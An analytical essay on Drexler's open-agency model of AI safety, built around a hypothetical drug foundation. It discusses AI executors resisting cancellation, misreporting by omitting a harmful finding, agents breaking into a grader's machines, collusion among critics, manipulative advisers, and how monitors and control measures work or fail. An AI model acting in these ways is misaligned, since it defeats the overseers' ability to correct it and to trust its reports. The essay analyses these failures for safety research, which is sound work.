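A penalty for using one resource limits a system's use of that resource only, and pushes the system towards resources without a penalty. Suppose the chemistry system can get equally good results by paying for experiments or by running simulations on the foundation's computers. If only the experiments count against its score, it should spend nothing on experiments and use as much computing time as it can get. A laboratory has many other resources without a penalty, such as the time of helpful staff, another team's chemicals, a permission that somebody granted years ago and forgot, and information about how the foundation will grade the work.

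Drexler is more careful about this in section 8 of the 2019 report than in his later summaries. He says optimisation will tend to reduce risk when the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and the system's score also includes penalties for resource use and for unintended effects that matter to people.

A bounded objective gives no value to effects that are far away or in the distant future, so the system won't aim at them, but it could still cause them by accident. If its objective covered only forty compounds, it wouldn't aim to poison a river, but it would have no reason to avoid doing so. If the objective also penalises that harm, a better optimiser will avoid it more reliably. This is a good argument against the common assumption that stronger optimisation is always more dangerous, because a more powerful optimiser in the calculation would settle closer to 23 units.

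Drexler also expected optimisation to limit what systems could do. A race car designed for speed, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. By the same reasoning, he thought that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. General models have made this part of the argument outdated, as they did his forecast of specialisation, so the costs have to influence what an executor does on the job and not only what it can do.

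Someone also has to foresee a harm, at least in general terms, before a plan can be penalized for it. Drexler's models of human approval would probably account for the poisoned river, since people's disapproval of it is easy to predict. They would do worse with a small effect that becomes serious only when thousands of systems cause it.

Some tasks consist of gathering resources. One commenter on the 2023 post asked how an open agency would handle sales, allocate a company's budget and do political messaging. In sales, the system is supposed to get money, so money counts as value in the calculation.

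In a more alarming example from the 2019 report, Drexler imagines a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts, with the ability to read and write anything on the internet. It could bet that an investment would lose value, then cause the loss by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. If its owners gave it a starting budget of $1,000 and a deadline of 30 June, it could still crash the grid before the deadline. Only limiting what the system may affect, or penalising the damage heavily enough, would help.

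### Cancelling a task

Drexler's claim about revisable plans is strongest for models that propose plans. A model that wrote a plan in an hour has finished its task, so the board can change the plan four years later without interrupting it. The claim is weaker for an executor in the middle of a task, because changing the plan can interrupt its work.

In the calculation with a price of one, the system expects 90 points from the task and loses 23 for the resources it uses, for a net score of 67. If the staff cancel the task on the first day, it scores nothing, so it gains from preventing the cancellation as long as doing so lowers its score by less than 67 points. Once it has spent its resources and is waiting for the result, it would lose the full 90 if the task were cancelled. The task's end date limits how long this incentive lasts, but not how strong it is. A clause in the plan that lets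 the foundation cancel at any time does not change the executor's score.

The foundation could change the score to credit the system with 67 points if it is cancelled at the start, so that the system would do equally well either way. AI safety researchers call this idea utility indifference. If the foundation credited 90 points instead, the system would do better by getting itself cancelled, perhaps by raising a false alarm about safety. With 40 points, it would still gain by resisting. The right amount also changes as the work goes on, so someone has to keep estimating it. A system that is indifferent to cancellation also has no reason to tell the staff if its off switch breaks.

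Another option is to deny the executor the power to resist. In the 2019 report, Drexler observes that ordinary software often relies on separate security services to protect it from tampering, and that these services let owners upgrade or replace the software. At the foundation, a separate service under the staff's control, rather than the chemistry system itself, would control access to the system's settings and the switch that stops it. This is probably the more practical remedy, but like a fixed budget, it relies on enforcement.

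An executor can also resist correction covertly. The staff rely on reports to decide whether to cancel a task, and in the foundation's programme the executor reported liver damage for only one of the two compounds that caused it. An executor that scores points for usable compounds gains from omitting the other. The staff found out because a separate monitoring system had read the laboratory records. Being able to revise the plan would have been useless without that second source of information, so here the separation of roles protects the foundation more than the revisable plan does.

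### The agency as a whole

Even if every executor has a well-bounded task, the organisation they belong to might still gather power or resist change. In section 6 of the 2019 report, Drexler argues that a system of rational AI agents need not behave like a single agent, contrary to a common assumption.

The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Drexler replies that very modest systems meet these conditions, including one that never acts, one that values all outcomes equally, and one that acts only once and so has no other choice to be inconsistent with.

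The theorem also doesn't turn a group of such agents into a maximiser. There is no standard way to combine the utilities of different agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can end up with a result that all of them would gladly exchange for another. The foundation's critics could show the same thing. Suppose the shortlist goes to a vote among three of them:

| Critic | Favourite | Next | Last |
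|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Pill | Antibody | Inhaled drug |
| Toxicity | Antibody | Inhaled drug | Pill |
| Patients' interests | Inhaled drug | Pill | Antibody |

Majorities prefer the pill to the antibody, the antibody to the inhaled drug, and the inhaled drug to the pill. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to rank each drug above itself. Drexler regards conflict among critics as useful to the client. He adds that a client can talk to one agent or to its competitor, but loses that choice if it treats them all as a single entity.

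This shows that a group of services need not act like one maximiser, though it still might. The three critics disagree about every drug, but all of them could work better with another $10 million, so they would vote unanimously for a larger budget. A group can have no coherent purpose and still consistently seek more money. The commenter who warned in 2023 about the pressure for larger budgets made a similar point, and explained in a later reply that the worry was about the system as a whole, assuming that the individual parts, including the people, were mostly aligned.

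A commenter under the same post, apparently Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, goes further. The commenter argues that systems with many parts, such as corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies, can have goals that are notoriously hard to change. The commenter also warns that a system can drift in a bad direction even if each part is ethical, as when good people work for a corporation that does harm. On this view, Drexler cannot infer from the division of roles that an open agency's goals will be easy to change, and someone would have to analyse a particular design in detail to find out.

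The calculation doesn't depend on how many systems share the work, which supports the earlier objection that a single agent can have time and budget limits too. Bounded tasks are therefore a separate safety measure that people can use with or without an open agency. An open agency adds someone other than the executor to set the limits, track time and spending, and notice when the executor exceeds the limits.

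Drexler partly answers the example of corporations in the 2026 essay, where he says that AI systems can be easier to steer than people, who have agendas and ambitions of their own. Employees defend their company because their careers, salaries and reputations depend on its survival. Another reader of the 2023 post compared the open agency to the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which officials have fixed responsibilities and written rules and hold their posts for life, though an AI executor can have such responsibilities and rules without a lifetime post.

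But an open agency also contains people. The foundation's director may not want to close a programme that employs sixty staff, and the company that supplies the executors earns more if the programme continues. Ant colonies are a harder case for Drexler, because careers can't explain why a colony protects itself. He could reply that evolution selected colonies for survival, whereas AI systems are engineered. Yet organisations that use AI also compete, and those that win and keep more money are more likely to last. An agency could come to protect itself through such selection even if none of its components had any interest in its survival.

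Leventov's comment also raises the question of whether goals should be easy to change. If a new prompt can redirect the foundation, anyone who gains control of the prompt can redirect it. Founders of charities often make a charity's purpose hard to change for this reason. Drexler's model needs some goals that a board can revise and some limits that the board cannot remove by itself, such as the ban on experiments outside licensed laboratories.

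Drexler anticipated much of this in his 2019 report. He argues that a whole economy of AI services would tend towards the same things as Bostrom's agent, including survival, better technology and more resources, because of many local incentives. For example, people keep software that provides a valuable service, and systems acquire resources by selling services, or by theft and fraud. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the growth of plants towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. An economy also grows and protects itself, and he thinks treating it as an agent may be useful without being accurate. He adds that it would be circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue such subgoals, since only an agent would have that motive.

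Whether a system as a whole makes plans matters for some dangers. An economy cannot pretend to be harmless for ten years and then strike, because that takes a planner. Planning matters much less for whether people can correct the system, since a harmful industry can survive decades of attempted reform without anyone planning the resistance.

He says that the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour must be a real concern, and he expects harmful interactions among services to be routine and researchers to learn to deal with them. He recommends research on designing stable and transparent systems and on how agent-like behaviour could arise in them. The flat statements of 2026 leave out most of these qualifications.

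### Keeping an executor within its assignment

Much of the safety in these examples depends on whoever enforces the limits. Suppose a security company tests the hacking skills of some AI agents by giving them a weekend and a fixed amount of computing time to break into a practice computer. A grading program on another company's machines will score the results.

Reading the grading program would show the agents exactly what earns points, which helps on a test of any length. If nothing in their training or instructions discourages breaking into the other company's machines, they would have no reason not to do so to get the program. They would not need a lasting ambition of their own to do this, even in a task that ends on Sunday night.

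Drexler's claim about bounded tasks, as he worded it in January 2026, does not allow for a case like this. He could answer that a task is bounded only if limits on its scope are enforced. That would make the claim true by definition, and the practical question would become how to enforce the limits.

In an open agency, the agents would face checks beyond their own score. A critic could object to a plan that included the other company's machines, and a person could refuse it. If the agents left the machines out of the plan but used them anyway, stopping them would depend on a monitor noticing.

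Section 9 of the 2019 report suggests that a monitor could do this by watching which services a system calls on, without understanding what goes on inside a neural network. Drexler calls this a kind of mind reading. A system that organises food production has ordinary reasons to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help with making a nerve poison to put in food should set off a warning.

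The method works best when forbidden activity looks different from permitted activity. In the security company's test, the two look alike because the agents are supposed to use hacking tools, so the monitor would have to check every target against the assignment.

The same part of the report proposes limits on what a system can reach. A component cannot use or pass on information that it does not have, however it communicates with the others. The security company could therefore cut the agents' connection to everything except the practice computer. This only works if the barrier holds, and the agents have both the skill and a reason to get round it. Drexler warns that accidents and abuse are still possible with such controls.

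Experiments are needed to measure how much separate planners, reviewers and monitors would help. Failures of agents working alone can't settle this, because a defender of the open agency model could attribute any of them to a missing role. A fair test would give the same models the same assignments twice, once alone and once with these roles, and count how often the agents left their scope and how often they tried to avoid being stopped.

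## Can planners and critics that nobody trusts produce plans that can be trusted?

Suppose one of the twelve plans for the lung drug contains a serious fault. The critics protect the foundation only if at least one of them notices the fault and reports it. They could fail because they cooperate with the proposer to hide it, or because they all overlook it. In both cases the board would read the same report, with no mention of the fault.

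Drexler argues that people can get trustworthy answers from AI systems that they do not trust individually. He made the argument in section 20 of his 2019 report and published an adapted version in 2025 as the core of *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In a footnote there, he explains that Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish this idea of checks and balances among diverse systems.

### When collusion would fail

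Collusion is secret cooperation among AI systems whose job is to check one another. People who oppose using AI to check AI often argue that unaligned systems would inevitably collude, so adding more of them would not help. If they are right, nobody could safely use very capable AI for drug programmes or for work on AI safety.

Drexler accepts for the sake of argument that any component might deceive people in pursuit of its own goal. He then asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system. He lists conditions that help collusion and matching conditions that disrupt it, and gives an ordinary engineering reason for preferring each of the disruptive conditions.

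| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Ordinary reason to choose the disrupting condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Several competing proposers give better answers |
| Effect of one defector | Collusion survives | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Several critics catch more bad answers |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have opposed jobs anyway |
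| Communication | Any two systems can exchange information | Information flows through a few limited channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions, mostly hidden from the others | Fixed models without memory give stable results |
| Shared knowledge | Every system knows all of the above | Systems lack much of this knowledge | Each system trains on what its task requires |

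He added the row on communication in 2025. The row on repetition comes from elementary game theory. Two petrol stations on the same road can keep prices high for years, because each sees the other's price every morning and can retaliate the day after a price cut. A critic that runs once, keeps no memory and never learns what the other critics reported cannot punish one that broke an agreement.

Drexler concludes that resistance to collusion requires little sacrifice, since good engineering favours it anyway. This is most convincing for the use of several competing systems, because a client who wanted a good plan would already ask several proposers and critics. The other conditions can hinder the work. The foundation would like its critics to remember why the last trial failed. A toxicity critic that receives only the information it needs may not know that many patients also take a blood thinner.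 Critics that can read one another's objections can improve on them. Developers would therefore have practical reasons to relax these conditions, and somebody would have to defend them deliberately.

The argument concerns what Bostrom calls oracles, systems that only answer questions. Drexler counts a plan as an answer and assumes that developers can control what information reaches a system in training and in use. These assumptions suit proposers and critics, which work from a prompt. An executor in a laboratory gets information from instruments, suppliers and staff, so the foundation would find it harder to keep the executors apart.

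### Five critics with one blind spot

Critics that never collude can still miss the same bad plans. If five critics each catch a bad plan with probability 0.6, and their errors are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. A single critic would have to catch 99 bad plans out of 100 to do as well, so mediocre critics can make a good panel if their errors are independent.

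Now suppose that one bad plan in five falls into a blind spot that all five critics share, and that they remain independent on the rest. The chance that they all miss a bad plan becomes

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.21

The panel now misses 21 per cent of bad plans instead of 1 per cent. Five more critics with the same blind spot would bring this down only to 20 per cent, and adding more could not bring it below that.

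Both figures assume that a single objection stops a plan, but that rule can also block good plans. Suppose each critic wrongly objects to one good plan in five.

| Rule | Bad plans that pass, independent critics | Bad plans that pass, shared blind spot | Good plans blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection stops the plan | 1% | 21% | 67% |
| Three of the five must object | 32% | 45% | 6% |

A foundation that gave every critic a veto would throw away two-thirds of its good plans. Majority voting would keep most of them but would let a coalition of three critics protect a bad plan, which restores a condition that helps collusion. Drexler avoids this choice by making critics advisory, so someone looks into each objection and decides whether it has merit. The 1 per cent figure then depends on people having the time and knowledge to assess every objection.

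Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied this trade-off with 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four sets of yes-or-no screening questions. In their mathematical model, shared errors also limit how far majority voting can reduce mistakes, however large the committee. Setting the number of votes needed for approval by how harmful each kind of mistake is, while still treating errors as independent, reduced their measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50. This accounted for most of their overall reduction of about 16 per cent.

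### How alike are the errors?

How far this example applies to an open agency depends on how often different models fail on the same tasks. Evidence on this comes mostly from tests with known answers, where researchers can compare the models' mistakes question by question.

Models that are usually right will often agree, so a measure of their similarity has to remove the agreement expected by chance. Two independent models that each get 90 per cent of questions right will both be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will match on 82 per cent. If two models with the same accuracy match on 91 per cent, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and their similarity is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities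 that models assign to each answer.

They applied it to 130 models from a public leaderboard, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The tests were multiple choice, and the researchers did not establish why the mistakes were similar.

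Goel and colleagues also studied judges, models that decide whether another model's answer is correct without seeing the right one, which is close to a critic's job. They paired nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. The effect remained after they allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model, made by Alibaba, passed 71 per cent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a large Llama model, made by Meta. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model got 41 per cent right and the Llama model 51 per cent. The foundation's critics could similarly favour whichever proposer most resembles them, even with no intention to deceive.

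Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On another 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options, pairs drawn from 349 models did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company. They also found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake.

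Models that answer wrongly can be expected to agree more often than random choice would predict, because test writers include wrong options that look right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes many shared errors to such options. On its legal questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

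That last figure is encouraging for an open agency, which needs only one critic to raise the right objection. But the board must still recognise that critic among fifteen, when most of the others may agree on something false. Also, one of fifteen models will sometimes guess the right answer on a multiple-choice test, which is much less likely when a critic has to describe a fault in its own words.

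### How many critics is a panel worth?

Researchers can convert similarity into a number of independent votes. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, and the average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

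The nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another for 1,000 pairs of sentences. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. But Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included pairs that people disagree about, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable minority readings.

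A panel can have few effective votes and still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than any single judge in it. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same model family and 0.34 between judges of different families, so a new prompt added little compared with a new family. This is a problem for the cheapest version of Drexler's model, in which a single model plays all four of the foundation's critics with different prompts, because those critics would probably miss many of the same flaws.

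Buying critics from different companies may not be enough either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of the most capable judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among versions of Google's Gemini. These leading models shared fewer errors with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, than with each other. A foundation might therefore add a weaker critic that makes different mistakes. But in the same study, panels whose judges were more independent did not always have the most accurate majority vote.

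Comparing critics in pairs can also fail to show how often they all miss the same fault, which is the failure that matters most. For example, suppose two fair coin tosses for each faulty plan decide which of three critics miss the fault. Critic A misses it if the first coin lands heads, B if the second lands heads, and C if the coins match. Each critic misses half of the faults and any two are statistically independent, but all three miss the same fault a quarter of the time. If C instead misses the fault when the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but the three never all miss the same fault.

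Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and counts joint failures directly. On 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted about 2.1 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, so a handful of mistakes in the answer key would change the result. Chen also gave the models graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options, which are closer to planning because plans don't come with options either, and they all failed together on 12.7 per cent.

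Critics also have to predict whether a plan will work, and different models' predictions may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research in which people answered different questions.

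None of these studies tested critics on long plans, where a fault may show up in several places and give a critic more than one chance to find it. The foundation could measure the risk for itself by planting known faults in sample plans and counting how many get past every critic. It would learn more from that count than from the number of critics or the number of companies that made them.

### Would superintelligent systems cooperate anyway?

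Drexler's conditions are meant to hold for systems far more capable than those tested in these studies. In an online exchange with him, Yudkowsky thought it hubris to expect people to arrange such conditions. He argued that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, they would find a way to cooperate, whatever circumstances people put them in.

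Drexler replied that the argument had led people to dismiss promising approaches, and that dismissing them required something close to a theorem. He said Yudkowsky had offered only general remarks about smart entities. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to produce a formal proof. He accepted that some possible group of twenty superintelligent systems would include one that betrayed the others, but thought that using the betrayal to humanity's advantage would be a separate problem.

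The 2019 report already addressed the worst case, in which a nearly isolated system infers from very little evidence that others like it exist and that they would all arrive at the same secret plan. Drexler argues that a system this clever would also infer that there are systems unlike it, including judges and competitors with opposed objectives, and would therefore see that collusion is risky or impossible. He quotes Christiano, who thought that the case for robust collusion made many assumptions that nobody had yet stated explicitly.

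A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose a critic scores 10 points for exposing a bad plan and expects 100 points from a successful collusion, which fails if any other critic speaks up. If it thinks the others decide independently and each will keep quiet with probability *s*, collusion among *n* critics is worth 100 × *s*ⁿ⁻¹ points. With *s* = 0.9 and five critics, that is about 66 points, so the critic keeps quiet. With 23 critics it is just under 10, so the critic does better by speaking up. If *s* = 0.99, the foundation would need more than 200 critics.

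Drexler's conditions are meant to lower *s* by making the systems different and keeping them uncertain about each other. Yudkowsky in effect expects *s* to approach 1 as systems get smarter, at which point no practical number of critics would be enough. The formula also holds only if the critics decide separately. Copies of one model given similar prompts would tend to make the same decision, so a hundred copies might add little more doubt than one. The evidence on shared errors weakens Drexler's answer, which relies on the systems being unlike each other. But models that make the same mistakes in mathematics don't necessarily have the same goals, and Drexler's proposal can still give them opposed tasks.

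davidad took a position between the two. He found Drexler's case against collusion convincing, provided that designers took real care and used large groups of systems. For an unconstrained contest between only two systems, such as a debate in front of a judge, he agreed with Yudkowsky that collusion becomes nearly certain as the systems approach superintelligence.

The reward for exposing a fault also matters, and the foundation has some control over it. If a critic scored 70 points for a confirmed fault instead of 10, it would speak up even with four other critics and *s* = 0.9. But a large reward also encourages critics to report faults that do not exist, which brings back the difficulty of scoring them.

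### How much does choosing achieve?

Even with honest and varied critics, the plan still has to reflect what people want. One commenter on the 2023 post used information theory to argue that generating many proposals and choosing one adds little. Choosing one of two plans conveys at most one bit of information, and each doubling of the number of plans adds at most one more, so choosing one of *N* plans conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. Four billion plans is a generous upper limit, since somebody has to read them. Choosing among that many conveys at most 32 bits, or four bytes, while a plan for an advanced task contains at least several thousand bytes.

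The numbers are much smaller at the foundation, where choosing one of twelve plans conveys at most 3.6 bits and the board, which sees a shortlist of three, contributes at most 1.6. Nearly all the information in the chosen plan comes from sources other than this selection.

The commenter preferred repeated feedback, in which a model would produce two approaches, a person would say which was better, and the model would use the answer to produce the next two. Four billion proposals would allow two billion comparisons, which could convey up to two billion bits. The gain is modest for twelve proposals, where six comparisons convey up to six bits and a single choice among all twelve conveys up to 3.6. It is large for a thousand, where the comparisons convey up to 500 bits and a single choice up to about ten. The comparisons convey less if the model can partly predict the answers. An answer it could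 predict nine times out of ten conveys only about half a bit.

But the board also communicates through the prompt. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 500-word prompt conveys a few thousand bits before anyone proposes a plan. The prompt includes the goal, the budget and the ban on work outside licensed laboratories. Written objections also convey more information than a simple preference for one plan. A decision to stop the trial conveys at most one bit, but it may matter more than every other choice in the programme. The commenter is right that choosing among finished plans specifies very little, but Drexler's process gives people several other ways to shape the plan, and the choice still lets them refuse a plan that the prompt failed to rule out.

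Repeated feedback weakens one of the conditions that Drexler says disrupt collusion, because a proposer that learns from a long series of verdicts is no longer making a single decision without memory. The foundation could reduce the problem by starting a fresh run of the model with a new prompt that includes what the board disliked but not how particular critics had behaved.

Generating more plans also does harm when the score that ranks them is flawed. Suppose one plan in a thousand happens to rely on a laboratory test that the scoring system treats as far more reliable than it is. Such a plan gets a top score but is worthless. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a wide enough search will find plans that score well only because of the flaw.

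| Plans generated | Most information the choice can convey | Chance that at least one plan exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.6 bits | 1% |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 63% |
| 12,000 | 13.6 bits | Over 99.9% |

With 12,000 plans, about twelve would exploit the flaw, and they would almost certainly fill all three places on the shortlist. The board would then choose among three worthless plans with excellent scores. Adding critics would help only if their scores had different flaws.

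The foundation could instead pick its shortlist at random from the best-scoring tenth. Twelve of those 1,200 plans would be worthless, so each place on the shortlist would have a 1 per cent chance of going to one of them. AI safety researchers call a system that chooses this way a quantiliser. It is safer because it relies less on the score. Selecting the top tenth uses only 3.3 bits of information from the score, however many plans there are. Drexler's proposers can generate a huge number of plans, but the foundation should not just take the one with the highest score.

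### Advice and persuasion

Advisers might talk the people who make the final choice into a bad plan. In section 25 of his 2019 report, Drexler proposes rewarding an adviser only for the result expected if the client follows its advice, which removes the gain from manipulation. He bases this on the fact that the expected result of an action, given that someone takes it, does not depend on how likely they are to take it.

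This holds for a single client whose situation is fixed, but it is harder to apply when developers score advisers on real outcomes, because they see the outcome of a plan only for clients who accepted it. Suppose half of an adviser's clients would gain 100 points from a plan and the other half 20. If everyone accepts, the average gain is 60. If the adviser words its advice so that the second group declines, the average among those who accepted rises to 100, even though each client who declined missed a gain of 20. This again gives the adviser a reason to influence clients' decisions. Developers could avoid this by estimating the result for every client, including those who declined, but the accuracy of the reward would then depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

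Drexler expected manipulation to continue even with better rewards. He thought people would use AI to spread deception on a vast scale for profit and power, and that this would probably be the leading concern. He wrote that countermeasures would probably also need AI that communicates with large audiences.

The evidence that AI can manipulate people has since become much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and earned bonuses for success. The debaters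 moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Training the debaters against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

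The researchers had told the AI to persuade, so these findings concern its ability to persuade, while section 25 concerns incentives. An adviser with the right reward might never use this ability against its client, but the ability makes a mistake in the reward more serious. If the foundation rewarded its adviser for results in general, the adviser might double the chance that the board accepted its advice by playing down the risks of the inhaled drug, and a more persuasive adviser would gain more from doing so.

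The AI's method of persuasion is a particular problem for an open agency. Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed it to argue by providing information, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. Across humans and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. An adviser trying to manipulate the foundation's board could therefore look like one that had written the unusually thorough briefing the board asked for.

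The same experiments suggest that the foundation could limit the length of each adviser's brief. When the AI had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about a minute and a half before each reply, it was no more persuasive than the trained debaters. But a short brief leaves out things the board needs to know, so the limit would work best if members could ask for more detail on particular points.

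A board is also in a better position than the participants, who talked to a stranger for a few minutes in a paid survey. The board has a month, documents and critics who disagree. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for the board's decisions, because by then the foundation would have spent most of its first $10 million. Knowing more about the issue gave only modest protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

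Each participant heard from one persuader at a time, while an open agency would give the board one AI that argues for a plan and others that attack it. Opposing advisers could cancel each other's influence, but they would not necessarily lead the board to the truth. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and the adviser with more claims might win. The foundation's staff would do better to check the claims against laboratory records and published trials before the board reads them.

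## When would a single agent be faster, cheaper or better?

In the foundation's drug programme, twelve plans cost more than one, the critics take time to read them, and the board takes a month to choose. A rival could avoid this expense and delay by giving one capable agent the same $200 million. If the rival regularly got better drugs sooner, other foundations would copy it, and few people would use open agencies, however safe they were.

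Drexler argues that a single agent would have little advantage. Section 12 of his 2019 report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", and in it he argues that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. He expects scientific curiosity and old ambitions to lead some people to build general agents anyway. But he thinks military and economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare are stronger motives, and that none of them requires such an agent. Careful developers also compare several proposals, ask for independent reviews and have one team attack what another has built, all of which require independent contributors.

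Part of Drexler's claim is true by definition. He defines the services as comprehensive and counts coordinating other services behind one seamless interface as a service too, so there can be no useful job that an agent could do and the services could not. But the definition doesn't settle how quickly or cheaply the services would do the job, and most of the serious objections are about speed and cost.

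### Choosing from a good menu

In section 27, Drexler expects competition to make people hand over decisions to AI wherever it decides faster and better, as in steering vehicles, launching defensive missiles and trading on financial markets. He calls these decisions tactical. Strategic plans guide action over months or years, so their quality matters more than how fast they are chosen, and people can get that quality by choosing from options that AI suggests. He concludes that, unless people can be highly confident in the AI's choices, giving up strategic control would bring growing risks for benefits that shrink until they are slight.

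The benefit of letting an AI system choose the plan is small only if every plan on the menu is nearly as good as the best one. Suppose the system rates three plans at 100, 97 and 95 points. A board that picked one at random would average about 97, so it would lose little by keeping the choice. If the ratings were 100, 60 and 20, a random pick would average 60, and letting the system decide would look much more attractive.

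Chess offers some evidence on how long people remain useful as choosers. In advanced chess, people compete with the help of chess programs. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces its history. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to the programs but still contributed a great deal by picking among the moves the programs suggested, which is very close to Drexler's menu. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, decided more and more games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

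Chess differs from the foundation's decision in two ways that support Drexler's argument. First, a chess player makes perhaps forty choices in a game, so a player who errs once in a hundred choices makes at least one error in about a third of games. A board with the same error rate that makes five choices in eight years has about a 5 per cent chance of making one. Second, everyone agrees on the goal in chess, so the person choosing a move adds no information about what people want. The foundation's board does add some, because it has to weigh a small, nearly certain benefit against a large, unlikely one.

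### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If people take a fraction *h* of the time and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

In Gwern's example, a person causes half the delay in a trading system, so the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The same formula applies to slower work. Suppose a board's decisions take one month of every twelve:

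| Speed-up of everything else | Speed-up of the whole process | Share of the time that the board takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8% |
| 10 times | 5.7 times | 48% |
| 100 times | 10.8 times | 90% |
| No limit | 12 times | Nearly all |

As AI improves, more work could therefore be done in the month that people spend deliberating. This matters less in medicine, because patients don't fall ill or recover faster when analysis speeds up. It matters most in work that is mostly computation, such as writing software. A software company could reduce the delay by starting on tasks common to all the shortlisted plans while its managers decide, but it would still be slower than a rival whose agent didn't wait for approval.

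### Conflict and fast markets

War is the hardest case for an open agency. Military writers describe a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that completes it faster can respond before its opponent has adjusted. A reader who replied to Drexler in 2023 argued that people will build single agents anyway, because they are powerful and commercially attractive. Defenders would then need aligned "guardian" agents that could complete the cycle as quickly. The reader also thought a single model with the whole operational picture would coordinate better across fronts.

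Another participant in the discussion answered that armed forces would reject a system that modifies itself, because the version they tested would not be the one they used. The reader did not think self-modification was important. The argument about competition was harder to answer. If one side automates slightly more of its forces, the other has to follow, and if this continues, both automate everything.

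Drexler's main reply is that people can take their time deciding on a strategy that includes fast responses. In section 29, he adds that defenders could give their security systems far more resources than an attacker has for gathering intelligence, planning and responding. That reply depends on defenders having such services before anyone has a comparable agent, which he expects.

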